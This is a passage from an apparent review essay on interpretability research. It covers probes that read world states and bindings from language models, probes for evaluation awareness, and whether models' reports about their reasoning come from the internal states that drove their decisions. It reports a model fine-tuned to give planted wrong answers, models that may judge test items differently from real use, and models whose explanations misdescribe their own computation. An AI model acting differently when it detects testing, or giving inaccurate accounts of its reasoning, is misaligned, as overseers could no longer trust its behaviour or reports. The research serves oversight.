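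For each beaker, the researchers averaged the activations over the words that describe its initial contents. They also had the network encode a sentence for every state the beaker could end up in, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", and trained a probe to use the averaged activations to pick the sentence that matched the beaker's final contents. This can work in T5 because later words influence the activations for earlier words.

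In a talk, Andreas (2021) showed that the probe's accuracy varied from word to word. In one of the networks, the probe identified a beaker's final contents 74 per cent of the time from the word for that beaker's colour, but only about 35 per cent from the word for the next beaker's colour. The network seemed to keep most of its information about each beaker where the text introduces that beaker. Andreas compared this to a set of file cards, one for each thing in a story, which a reader updates as the story goes on. When Li, Nye and Andreas edited the activations, the text that the networks went on to write changed in predictable ways.

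In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that they could then use probes to decode which squares held which pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to encode a different board, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit it. That is hard to explain if the network had not encoded the board and the probes, which were more complex than linear classifiers, had worked it out from the moves.

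An Othello network has little to do except track the board, but a model that reads ordinary text may not need a complete picture of what the text describes. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) examined language models' predictions on texts about procedures and got less favourable results than probing had. The models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

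*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something similar for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The model read about people putting objects into boxes and moving them from one box to another. Probes on the activations at the last word found no consistent record of what was in all the boxes. The information may still have been in the model, spread over the earlier words, and the model could have collected what it needed about a particular box once a question named it. If language models often work like this, an elicitation question about motives might lead a model to combine information that it never combines when it gives a verdict.

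### Keeping track of who lives where

To understand "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", a reader has to keep track of who lives where. A probe that detected only the names and countries would give the same result if Alice and Bob swapped homes. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) found a way to decode the pairing as well, using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

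Their method builds on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that the activations for such words are roughly the sum of two parts. One encodes the word's content and the other works like a tag:

activations for "Alice" = content of "Alice" + name tag 1

activations for "Laos" = content of "Laos" + country tag 1

activations for "Bob" = content of "Bob" + name tag 2

activations for "Peru" = content of "Peru" + country tag 2

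The model treats name tag 1 and country tag 1 as a match, although the two may be different lists of numbers. If a researcher swaps Alice's tag with Bob's, the model answers that Alice lives in Peru.

To read the tags in a new text, Feng and colleagues had to find which directions in the activations carry them. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers. They first shifted the two name tags to their midpoint, and did the same with the country tags. This removed the information about who lived where, so the model gave the right country a probability of about one half. They then calculated which small changes to a name's and a country's activations, made together, would raise that probability again, using its second derivative with respect to the two changes. They kept the 50 most important directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, and called the space spanned by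 these directions the "binding subspace".

Feng and colleagues found the subspace using texts about two people, then tested it on texts about three. When they swapped the part of the activations in the subspace between two of the names, the model assigned each of those people the other's country. Swapping randomly chosen subspaces did not have this effect unless it also changed the content. The model therefore uses the tags to answer questions about where a person lives.

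### From tags to a list of facts

The next step was to turn activations into a list of facts, which Feng and colleagues call propositions. Each of their texts gives a country, a favourite food and an occupation for each of two people, making six facts to recover. For example, Carol might live in Italy, eat apples and work as a secretary, while Samuel lives in Japan, eats salmon and works as a cleaner.

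Researchers trained separate probes for names, countries, foods and occupations. To get the pattern for "Italy", they averaged the activations for that word over many texts and subtracted the average for all the countries. For a new word, the country probe returns the country whose pattern fits best, or none if no pattern fits well enough. Once the probes have found "Carol", "Samuel" and "Italy" in a text, a program compares the tag on "Italy" with the tags on the two names and assigns the country to the name whose tag matches better.

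The probes' training texts all followed one template of plain sentences. Feng and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite similar texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They compared the probes' results with Tulu's answers to direct questions about each person.

They also tried to make the answers wrong. In one test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the text. In another, they trained Tulu further to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, as someone might to plant a hidden fault in a model.

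The table shows how often each method got all six facts right and the average overlap between its list and the correct one. Overlap is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A list with five correct facts and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Answers: all six right | Probes: all six right | Answers: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
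| English story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English story, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish story, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When nothing interfered with the answers, asking Tulu was at least as good as probing it, and for English stories it was much better at getting the whole list right. The probes still recovered far more than which words were present. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap for English stories fell from 0.90 to 0.32. A program that detected every word but guessed whom it belonged to would score about the same, 3/9, because it would get three of the six facts right.

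The instruction to answer the opposite made Tulu's answers much less accurate but barely changed the probes' results. Because the instruction came before the story, it could have affected the activations for every word that followed, but they evidently still encoded who lived where. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of a text may stay accurate even when its output is wrong.

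The result is good evidence for that conclusion, but it doesn't show that Tulu ignored its representation of the story when it answered. A model that follows an instruction to give the opposite answer has not been misled about the story. It may well need to represent the right country to avoid naming it, so a false answer can depend on an accurate representation. The later training is harder to interpret. It lowered the probes' overlap from 0.78 to 0.68, perhaps because it damaged the representation, or because it changed the activations so that probes trained on the original model no longer fit them.

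### When the picture itself is biased

Feng and colleagues' test of gender bias is closer to the worry about moral judgements, because nobody told the model to answer wrongly. One text says that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The researchers had Tulu complete the sentence "The gender of the CEO is", and also checked whether the tag on "CEO" matched "male" or "female" better.

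Both methods made more mistakes when the text went against the stereotype, but the tags were considerably less biased than the answers. Feng and colleagues infer that bias enters at two points, first when the model connects the people in the text with their genders, and then when it answers a question about them. A probe avoids only the second bias. If Tulu has already linked the CEO with "male", a probe that reads the link correctly will produce the same mistake.

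*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with another method for reading such links. Prompting again did well on stereotypical texts and much worse on the others. Feng and colleagues' method was more robust, and the new method did better still on texts that went against the stereotype. So at least some of the bias in Feng and colleagues' readings may have come from their method rather than from how the model linked people to their genders.

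Both kinds of bias could matter in the example of the baby on the floor. A model might represent the narrator as a caring parent and still answer "wrong", because ETHICS-style questions about babies and floors usually describe accidents. Or it might represent the narrator as careless from the start. A probe could in principle distinguish these cases, even though the verdict is the same in both.

No one could do this with Feng and colleagues' existing probes, which cover only 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, and decode only facts stated in the text. Most of what makes a stated scenario interesting, such as a motive or a norm, is not in the text. For example, the sentence about the baby doesn't contain the word "caring", so a program would have no tag for it to compare with the narrator's.

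*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* points to a related limit, which is that probes of this kind can't find a proposition the researchers did not anticipate. An elicitation question can bring out such a proposition. No researcher would have thought to probe for Macaw's norm about shirt sizes, but once Macaw had produced it, researchers could have used it to decide what to probe for next.

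Even for countries and occupations, the probes are less reliable on more complicated texts. With three people, the tags of the second and third were hard to tell apart, although swapping them still changed the answers. The tags also depend partly on the order of the names and attributes. Tulu's answers also became less reliable when the order was unusual, so the probes may have picked up a real weakness in how the model reads.

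### What a character believes

A model reading a story often has to represent both what is true in the story and what a character believes. Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model answers questions about characters' beliefs in stories where people fill containers with drinks. One of their experiments, discussed by the blogger jackransome in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, used two prompts that differed only in the order of the people. The results indicated that the model finds the answer through pointers, which it assigns to names in order of appearance. These pointers resemble the tags that link Alice to Laos.

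A model may correctly report what the second person believes by looking up the drink paired with the second name, without representing what that person saw. This would work in a story where each character knows only about her own drink, but not for David and the wine, because the model also has to register that David was out when Marta moved the bottle. The experiment is a narrow basis for conclusions about belief in general because, according to jackransome, it used only two names at a time and 80 variations, and always asked about the second name.

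### Why a readable fact may go unused

The experiments on Othello and on Alice's country included interventions, so they provide stronger evidence than the many probing results that show only that a probe can read a fact. As with the questions that came without tools, a probe may succeed by picking up an obvious cue in the text. For example, a probe for a caring motive could learn to respond to the word "baby", which appears in many stories about caring people. It would then register a caring motive in "I laid the baby on the floor" even if the model had represented only the presence of a baby.

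Researchers can check for this in several ways. They can train the same kind of probe on a network with random settings, as Andreas did with the beakers, to see how well the probe does when the network has learned nothing. They can also give the probe's training examples arbitrary labels, a method called control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. A probe that learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones can learn almost anything, so its success is poor evidence about the model. Or they can compare the probe with a text-only classifier, as *Why2Speak* did.

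The choice of score can also create a false impression. In the experiment with Llama and the boxes, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 100 objects and warned that their score could be too high if every classifier answered "not present". Each object is absent from at least six of the seven boxes, so a classifier that had learned nothing about the story could be right most of the time by always giving that answer.

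Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, offer a more formal way to judge such results. They start from a causal model of how the training text was produced, with hidden variables that influence the words, then test whether the language model has learned to represent those variables. They applied this method to a language model trained on a grid-navigation task, where they knew the causal structure exactly, and found good evidence that the model had learned to represent the hidden variables. Nobody has such a causal model for stories about parents and babies, so it is harder to tell whether a probe has found a representation of the motive or a cluster of words that usually go with it.

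None of these checks shows whether the language model uses the information the probe detects. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) cites two studies from 2021 on this question. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model does not need for its task. Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. If the model's verdict on the baby stayed the same after information about the motive was removed, that would be evidence that the model does not use this information, but only if all of it had been removed.

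### A probe that depends on its prompt

A probe may also depend on the wording of the examples used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is relevant to moral judgements too, because "I laid the baby on the floor" looks more like a test item than something a user would write, and a model that recognised it as a test might judge it differently.

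Researchers commonly look for evaluation awareness by averaging a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. They score the resulting direction by how well it separates new test prompts from new ordinary ones. Some have then compared scores across models to find out whether larger models are better at noticing tests.

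Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task inside each prompt the same. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scores from one pair rose with model size (a correlation of +0.94), while scores from another fell (−0.82). These two pairs announced the test in the same words and differed only in how they presented ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

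A correlation across four models is weak evidence, but Noël also found positive and negative trends in two other model families. This may explain why Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that awareness increases with size while Manek (2026) reported the opposite. Each study used only one wording of the contrast, and the choice of wording could produce either result.

The directions themselves also differed. Noël compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37. Using more tasks would therefore not have solved the problem. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine pairs of wordings, even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

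The prompts used for scoring were also flawed. Most of the test prompts were multiple-choice questions about the model's own circumstances, while the ordinary prompts were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two sets almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). Noël then randomly reversed the labels "test" and "ordinary use" in the pairs of examples and built directions from the result, so that the directions could not contain any consistent information about testing. These directions still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores Manek had published for the same models. One reason is that researchers report the score for the best layer, and with dozens of layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction will score fairly well at some layer.

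Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. They may, and some of these directions may partly capture it. Chaudhary and colleagues' finding about size also held after the one correction Noël could apply, which lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. But a high score from one pair of wordings is weak evidence that a model has detected a test, and a difference between two models' scores is even weaker evidence.

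Feng and colleagues' probes for names and countries also come from averages over a single template, so the same worry applies. The researchers addressed it by testing the probes on stories and translations. The probe for names was right in 99 per cent of the English stories and 92 per cent of the Spanish ones. The probe for foods, which had been perfect on the template, was right in 85 per cent of the English stories and 58 per cent of the Spanish ones. Even something as concrete as a favourite food was harder to detect when the wording changed, and a motive can appear in many more forms. A researcher who contrasted "a loving parent" with "a cruel parent" might get a different direction from one who contrasted "she wanted to help" with "she wanted to hurt him".

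### Looking for the future a model did not choose

People who ask a model for a scenario often want to know which alternatives it considered. In a single-author preprint, Sion looked for such alternatives in the activations. The study is useful here mainly because Sion kept finding ways the results could mislead.

Sion gave Gemma 4 31B a description of a small network of states connected by arrows, with rewards at the ends. Gemma had to choose between actions A and B, which led down different branches, and reply with a single letter. Sion used Gemma because three other models were too poor at the task. He wanted to find out whether, when Gemma chose A, its activations just before the reply contained information about where B would have led.

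Sion's first idea was to look for the last state on the unchosen branch. But in all 300 trial cases, that state was paired with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without following any path. Sion therefore switched to the second state on the unchosen branch. The probe had to identify this state from six labels in both of two paired networks whose unchosen branches differed. Random guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 36, or 0.028.

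Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and ran the test once on new cases. The probe was right on both members of about six of the 293 pairs (0.020). A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and Gemma's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. Comparing the probe only with guessing would not have shown how much a program could learn without the activations.

The probe's failure to detect the path Gemma rejected reflects the probe's limitations more than what Gemma represented. Sion found that the probe could not identify even states printed in the prompt as part of the chosen branch. The states had arbitrary labels, and the probe received each label as a fixed list of numbers that did not depend on where the label appeared in the text. Other probes could read Gemma's choice from the same sort of activations almost perfectly, and the difference between the rewards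 nearly as well.

Sion then gave the probe the activations that Gemma had computed while reading each label. The probe's score rose to about 0.69, but this was no evidence that the activations contained anything specific to the unchosen path. Only two states in each network were at the second step, one on the chosen branch and one on the unchosen branch, so a probe that recognised the chosen one could find the other by elimination. A control that did exactly this scored 0.818.

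The repaired design removed this shortcut. The unchosen branch now split into two paths of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the second network of each pair, Sion swapped which path led to the reward, without changing the best action or the set of labels. The lines that made the swap came after the labels the probe used, so Gemma's activations for those labels were identical in both networks. A decoder that had only those activations and Gemma's choice would give the same answer for both networks and be right for only one, for an accuracy of 0.50. A probe could do better only by using the activations just before Gemma's reply.

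Sion also had to change the scoring rule. The plan had been to count the pairs in which the probe got both answers right, assuming that guessing would do this a quarter of the time. But a probe with no relevant information might still tend to give opposite answers for the two networks, and so get both right half the time. In a simulation of such a probe, the planned rule produced a false positive every time. Sion therefore scored each network separately against 0.50.

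To check that the new probe worked, Sion also required it to identify a state on the chosen branch from twelve labels at least 80 per cent of the time. At first it was right only 40 per cent of the time, so Sion treated the result about the unchosen branch as inconclusive. With more training examples and a different layer, it reached 89 per cent. It also correctly identified which path continued on the chosen branch 76 per cent of the time.

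On the unchosen branch, this better probe had an accuracy of 0.521 (p = 0.18). If the activations had contained no relevant information, chance would have produced a result at least this good about 18 per cent of the time, so the result is no reason to think the probe had detected the unchosen future.

The result is also not a good reason to think the model didn't represent the future. The interval around it runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is still possible. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of networks would have only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and decided not to run one. The probe's success on the chosen branch shows that it can read some states, but the model might represent a rejected path in a different form.

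The probe also used Gemma's activations from only two places, over the labels and just before the reply. Information about the swap could have been present at the lines that made it but not carried forward, because choosing A didn't require it. When Sion put those lines before the labels, the probe's accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 0.703. Simpler controls did much worse, though Sion ran that comparison only after seeing the data. The activations in that arrangement apparently contained some information about the unchosen branch.

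Even a clear success would not have shown that Gemma imagined what would happen after B. The rewards were printed in the prompt, so Gemma could have found the right path by working backwards from them. Asking Gemma afterwards where B would have led would not help either, because the whole network is still in the prompt and Gemma could answer correctly by rereading it.

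## Whether reports and decisions come from the same internal state

A model can imagine a scenario that includes the correct motive behind a verdict, but base that scenario on general knowledge about parents. The scenario and the verdict share a source only if the same internal state produces both.

A language model's report of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum. Another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

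Claude presumably learned to add from many sums, and to explain addition from texts that teach it. Those texts describe carrying. If Claude had happened to add by carrying, its explanation would have been true, but it would probably have given the same one.

Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network that most language models are, because its developers trained it to say so and not because it examined its own structure. Lindsey therefore sets three conditions for introspection besides accuracy. The report must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes were different. The state must also influence the report inside the network, because a model that writes three gloomy sentences and then calls itself gloomy may have read its own text. Finally, the model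 must register the state before putting it into words, rather than just producing a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey says that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested whether models' reports are grounded in their internal states by changing the activations of several Claude models and asking them what they noticed. He recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for similar requests about other words, which left a pattern representing the concept of bread. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

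The added pattern also makes the model more likely to say "bread", so the word alone is weak evidence that the model detected the pattern. Lindsey counted a response as successful only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning that concept. One failed response began by denying any injection, described the model's state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then correctly reported a thought about amphitheaters. The model could have inferred the injection from the odd phrase it had already written.

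Across 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The 20 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because Lindsey picked the best of many settings, but a model that was guessing would hardly ever name the right concept, so picking the best setting can't account for the result.

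Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. They did not have this effect on unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". In another version, he told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming an injection. The model still succeeded 18 per cent of the time.

Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. With stronger injections, it talked only about the concept instead of answering the question. Variants that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and notes that the mechanism may be narrow and that models never face such injections in normal use. He also warns that the experiment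 verifies only that the model detected an injection and identified the concept. Other details, such as Opus 4.1's description of an injected thought as "overly intense", may be embellishment.

These trials show that a planted state can affect what the model reports, but they don't give the model a decision to make. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to doing so. He inserted "bread" as the model's own response to something unrelated, then asked about it in the next turn. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that response, the model accepted the word as intentional.

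The model's report about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, as grounding requires. But the report was false, since Lindsey had supplied the word and the injected state had played no part in producing it. A report can describe a real internal state and be wrong about what that state caused. If Opus 4.1 reports that it judged the parent kindly because it pictured a sleepy newborn, the picture may be present in its activations but have had no effect on the verdict.

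### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

A trial in Lindsey's experiment succeeds only if the model both detects an injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked whether one mechanism does both. They repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts.

Depending on the layer, 4 to 54 per cent of Qwen's usable responses reported an injection, but only 1 to 14 per cent named the right concept. Llama's ranges were 4 to 32 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

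"Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21 per cent of Llama's, and was Llama's most common wrong guess too. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models could partly identify an injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such connection, and infer that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

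They also asked Qwen control questions with the same sort of preamble as the question about injected thoughts: whether it detected a thought injected into another model, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen reported injections into the other model as often as into itself, so a "yes" at those layers is no evidence of introspection. At other layers it reported them mainly in itself. Even with one of these better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29 per cent of the time and answered "yes" about the cow 16 per cent of the time. The evidence for introspection is that it claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than that.

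These controls also matter for Lindsey's result. An injection might make a model say "yes" to odd questions about its mind, and the added pattern might then make it say "bread". That response would meet all of his criteria for success. His unrelated questions might not reveal the problem, since Lederman and Mahowald also found little bias towards "yes" when they asked Qwen plain questions.

Three further experiments separated noticing from naming:

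- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" in the conversation before the question with the concept itself, such as "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6 to 24 per cent. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was smaller, from 23 to 34 per cent.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to respond. Qwen detected it almost as often as before, but with injections at middle and later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
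- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

All three fit an account in which the model first notices a disturbance and then needs either a clue or continued steering to find the right word. They don't quite prove that it had no access to the concept. The wrong guesses come only from trials in which the model failed to name the concept, so they are weak evidence about the trials in which it succeeded. For injections at the earlier layers, stopping the injection before the response made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Lederman and Mahowald answer that an injection may leave traces that affect later words without the model recognising them.

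If this is right, a model's detailed report can be based on something it really detected, even if it detected almost none of the details. For example, it might detect only that something about the baby on the floor is unusual, and then describe a careless parent because carelessness is the standard explanation for babies on floors.

### Looking for shared machinery

Concept injection tests whether an internal state affects a report. To find out whether the report and the decision share a source, a researcher also has to trace the decision. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did both in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, for preferences they had taught a model.

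They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious people. Gregor Samsa, for example, had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers gave each person a random weight from −100 to 100 for every attribute, and trained the model to choose the option with the higher total:

value of an option = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

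Here pᵢ is the weight for attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, and the fraction rescales each attribute to between 0 and 1. The model received only the options and the correct choices, not the weights. Because the weights were random, the model could not infer them from common sense about washing machines.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices, much as Freedman and Toni did with drugs. After 1,000 steps of training, the model chose well, and the weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones. Its reports were still poor, since the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those inferred from its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the reports had become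 accurate although nobody had trained the model to give them.

Atkinson and colleagues then used these two versions to make pairs of models to compare. They added an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to each version and trained the adapter on one new person's choices. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately.

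For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the model's choices and, separately, how much it contributed to its reports. This gave two long lists of numbers, one for each task, which they compared by cosine:

attribution similarity = cosine(contributions to choices, contributions to reports)

The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate reporters, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate reporters, the contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but those to choices peaked at layer 49. Their preferences may have been stored too late in the network for the mechanism that produces reports to use them.

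Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and checked how well the model did the other. In models that reported accurately, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups of weights to restore the same share of the adapter's effect. The second intervention used the smaller Qwen3-14B, which normally learned the choices but could not report them accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, while training only later layers did not help. So a model can act consistently on a preference but be unable to report it because of where in the network the preference was learned.

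The similarity scores are less useful for judging a particular report. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal, and Atkinson and colleagues say the method distinguishes groups of models, not individual ones. Also, every accurate reporter was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions could explain some of the gap between the groups. Comparing only the 100 characters built on the earlier version avoids this problem. Among them, accuracy and similarity were only weakly correlated, at 0.197, with an interval that almost reached zero.

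Some models that reported their preferences accurately also had low similarity. The measure may have missed what their choices and reports shared, or the models may have been what Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulators, which report their preferences accurately through a process that does not depend on those preferences. Nobody could distinguish a correct confabulator from an introspective model by its reports alone, though for ordinary purposes this might not matter. The difference would become visible if a model's decisions changed but its reports stayed the same.

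### How a question changes the state it asks about

The preferences Atkinson and colleagues studied were fixed in the model's weights, so they were the same in both conversations. A model's view of a particular scene exists only in its activations, and asking about it adds new activations that may differ from those behind the decision. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured how much a question changes this kind of internal state.

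Researchers studied eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in 800 conversations of ten turns each. They trained probes for four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and checked that steering along each probe's direction changed the models' responses as expected. At every turn, they asked the model to rate itself on the same states from 0 to 9, for example by asking how happy it was right now. They then removed the question so it could not affect later turns.

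The researchers read each probe over the model's last response, before the question, and again just before the model gave its rating. The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier reading. A rise of one standard deviation in the probe's score went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the later reading. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the probes' scores for all three fell.

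Any question seems to shift the probe's score. The rating question moved it by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary response, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. A uniform shift would still leave happier conversations with higher scores than less happy ones, but the rating question also changed the order. The median correlation between scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses was 0.50, compared with only 0.12 between an ordinary response and the answer to the rating question.

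The activations from before the question are still available, so the model could in principle use them to produce a number. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend on something internal. But they are not very specific. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and the models' ratings of their own state correlated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user's state as with their ratings of "the assistant".

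The later reading comes from the same forward pass that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to write. The probes may also measure the tone of a response rather than a lasting mood. Even if both objections hold, the rating's weak link with the earlier reading makes it a poor report of even the tone of the model's previous response. These are small models, though the larger ones in the study did not do clearly better or worse on this measure. When someone gets a verdict from a model and then asks how it felt about the parent, the answer may describe a state that the question helped to create.

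### Training reports to follow behaviour

Developers may be able to strengthen the connection between reports and decisions by training models to explain their own behaviour. But training also changes the model. If researchers record how a model behaves and then train it to describe that behaviour, it might end up describing how it behaved before the training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. In their main experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to answer a further question: if the hint were removed, how would its answer change? The correct replies always came from the original model's behaviour. During training, they also penalised changes in its ordinary answers:

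training loss = error in explanations + λ × change in ordinary answers

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some answers changed despite the penalty, so for some questions the correct explanation of the original model's behaviour was wrong for the trained model. In those cases, when the trained model's explanation matched either model's behaviour, it matched the trained model's 79 per cent of the time, even though all the training examples described the original model.

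The result held in two other tasks. One used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The model had to predict whether its verdict would change if a prompt presented the story in the first person instead of the third. When the explanations for its current and former behaviour differed, its prediction matched its current behaviour in 82 per cent of cases. The other task concerned refusals, and the figure was 63 per cent. Without the penalty, the models described their former behaviour better than their current behaviour.

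Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain its answer by reusing the computation that produced it. As long as most training examples fit the model's current behaviour, this is a good way to get them right, and it also gives the current answer where the examples are out of date. To test this, they took pairs of questions that had the same hint but on which the model behaved differently, and copied activations from one question to the other, one place in the network at a time. Where copying changed the answer, it also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty.

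The second figure shows that much of the correlation appears even when the explanation does not follow the model's own behaviour. Both tasks begin with the same text, and activations over the hint are likely to matter for any question about the hint, so two separate computations processing the same words would also produce some correlation. The rise to 0.89 is therefore better evidence of a common source than 0.89 alone.

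The explanations also matched behaviour that the model learned later. Guo and colleagues trained a model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, but gave it explanations only for ordinary questions. It correctly explained 90.5 per cent of its answers to the nonsense questions it had been trained on.

The conditions for such coupling are less clear. When Guo and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the training examples, coupling appeared only if at least 70 per cent of the examples fitted the model's current behaviour. Yet it also appeared when every explanation came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53 per cent of the time. Random errors may disrupt coupling more than another model's consistent habits do. The results of changing the speed of training also did not fit the researchers' hypothesis.

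The experiments are much closer to a real decision than concept injection is, and the Reddit task involves moral verdicts. But the questions always name the possible influence and ask only what would happen without it. A person who suspects that a user's remark swayed the verdict on the baby could use a model trained this way to check. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a model can reveal an influence that nobody suspects when it is asked to describe the scene.

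### Which internal content can reach speech

Researchers can build systems that translate a model's activations into text instead of asking the model. Guo and colleagues cite two recent examples, predictive concept decoders and natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. If the compressed version is text, a good reconstruction is evidence that the text preserves much of what the activations contain. It would not show that every sentence in the text is true, because words could come to have unusual meanings within the system. It also would not show that the model used the information to decide, which a researcher would have to test by intervening.

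Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did so with a simpler method, the Jacobian lens. It finds the words that a given pattern of activations makes a model ready to say. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the activations at one word alter the activations in the last layer, both at that word and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

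J = average of ∂(last-layer activations, here or later) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a set of activations by J estimates what those activations would contribute to the last layer. The model's usual output step can then turn that estimate into a score for every word. Because J is an average, a high score indicates a word the model could use if an occasion arose, not only the word it is about to write.

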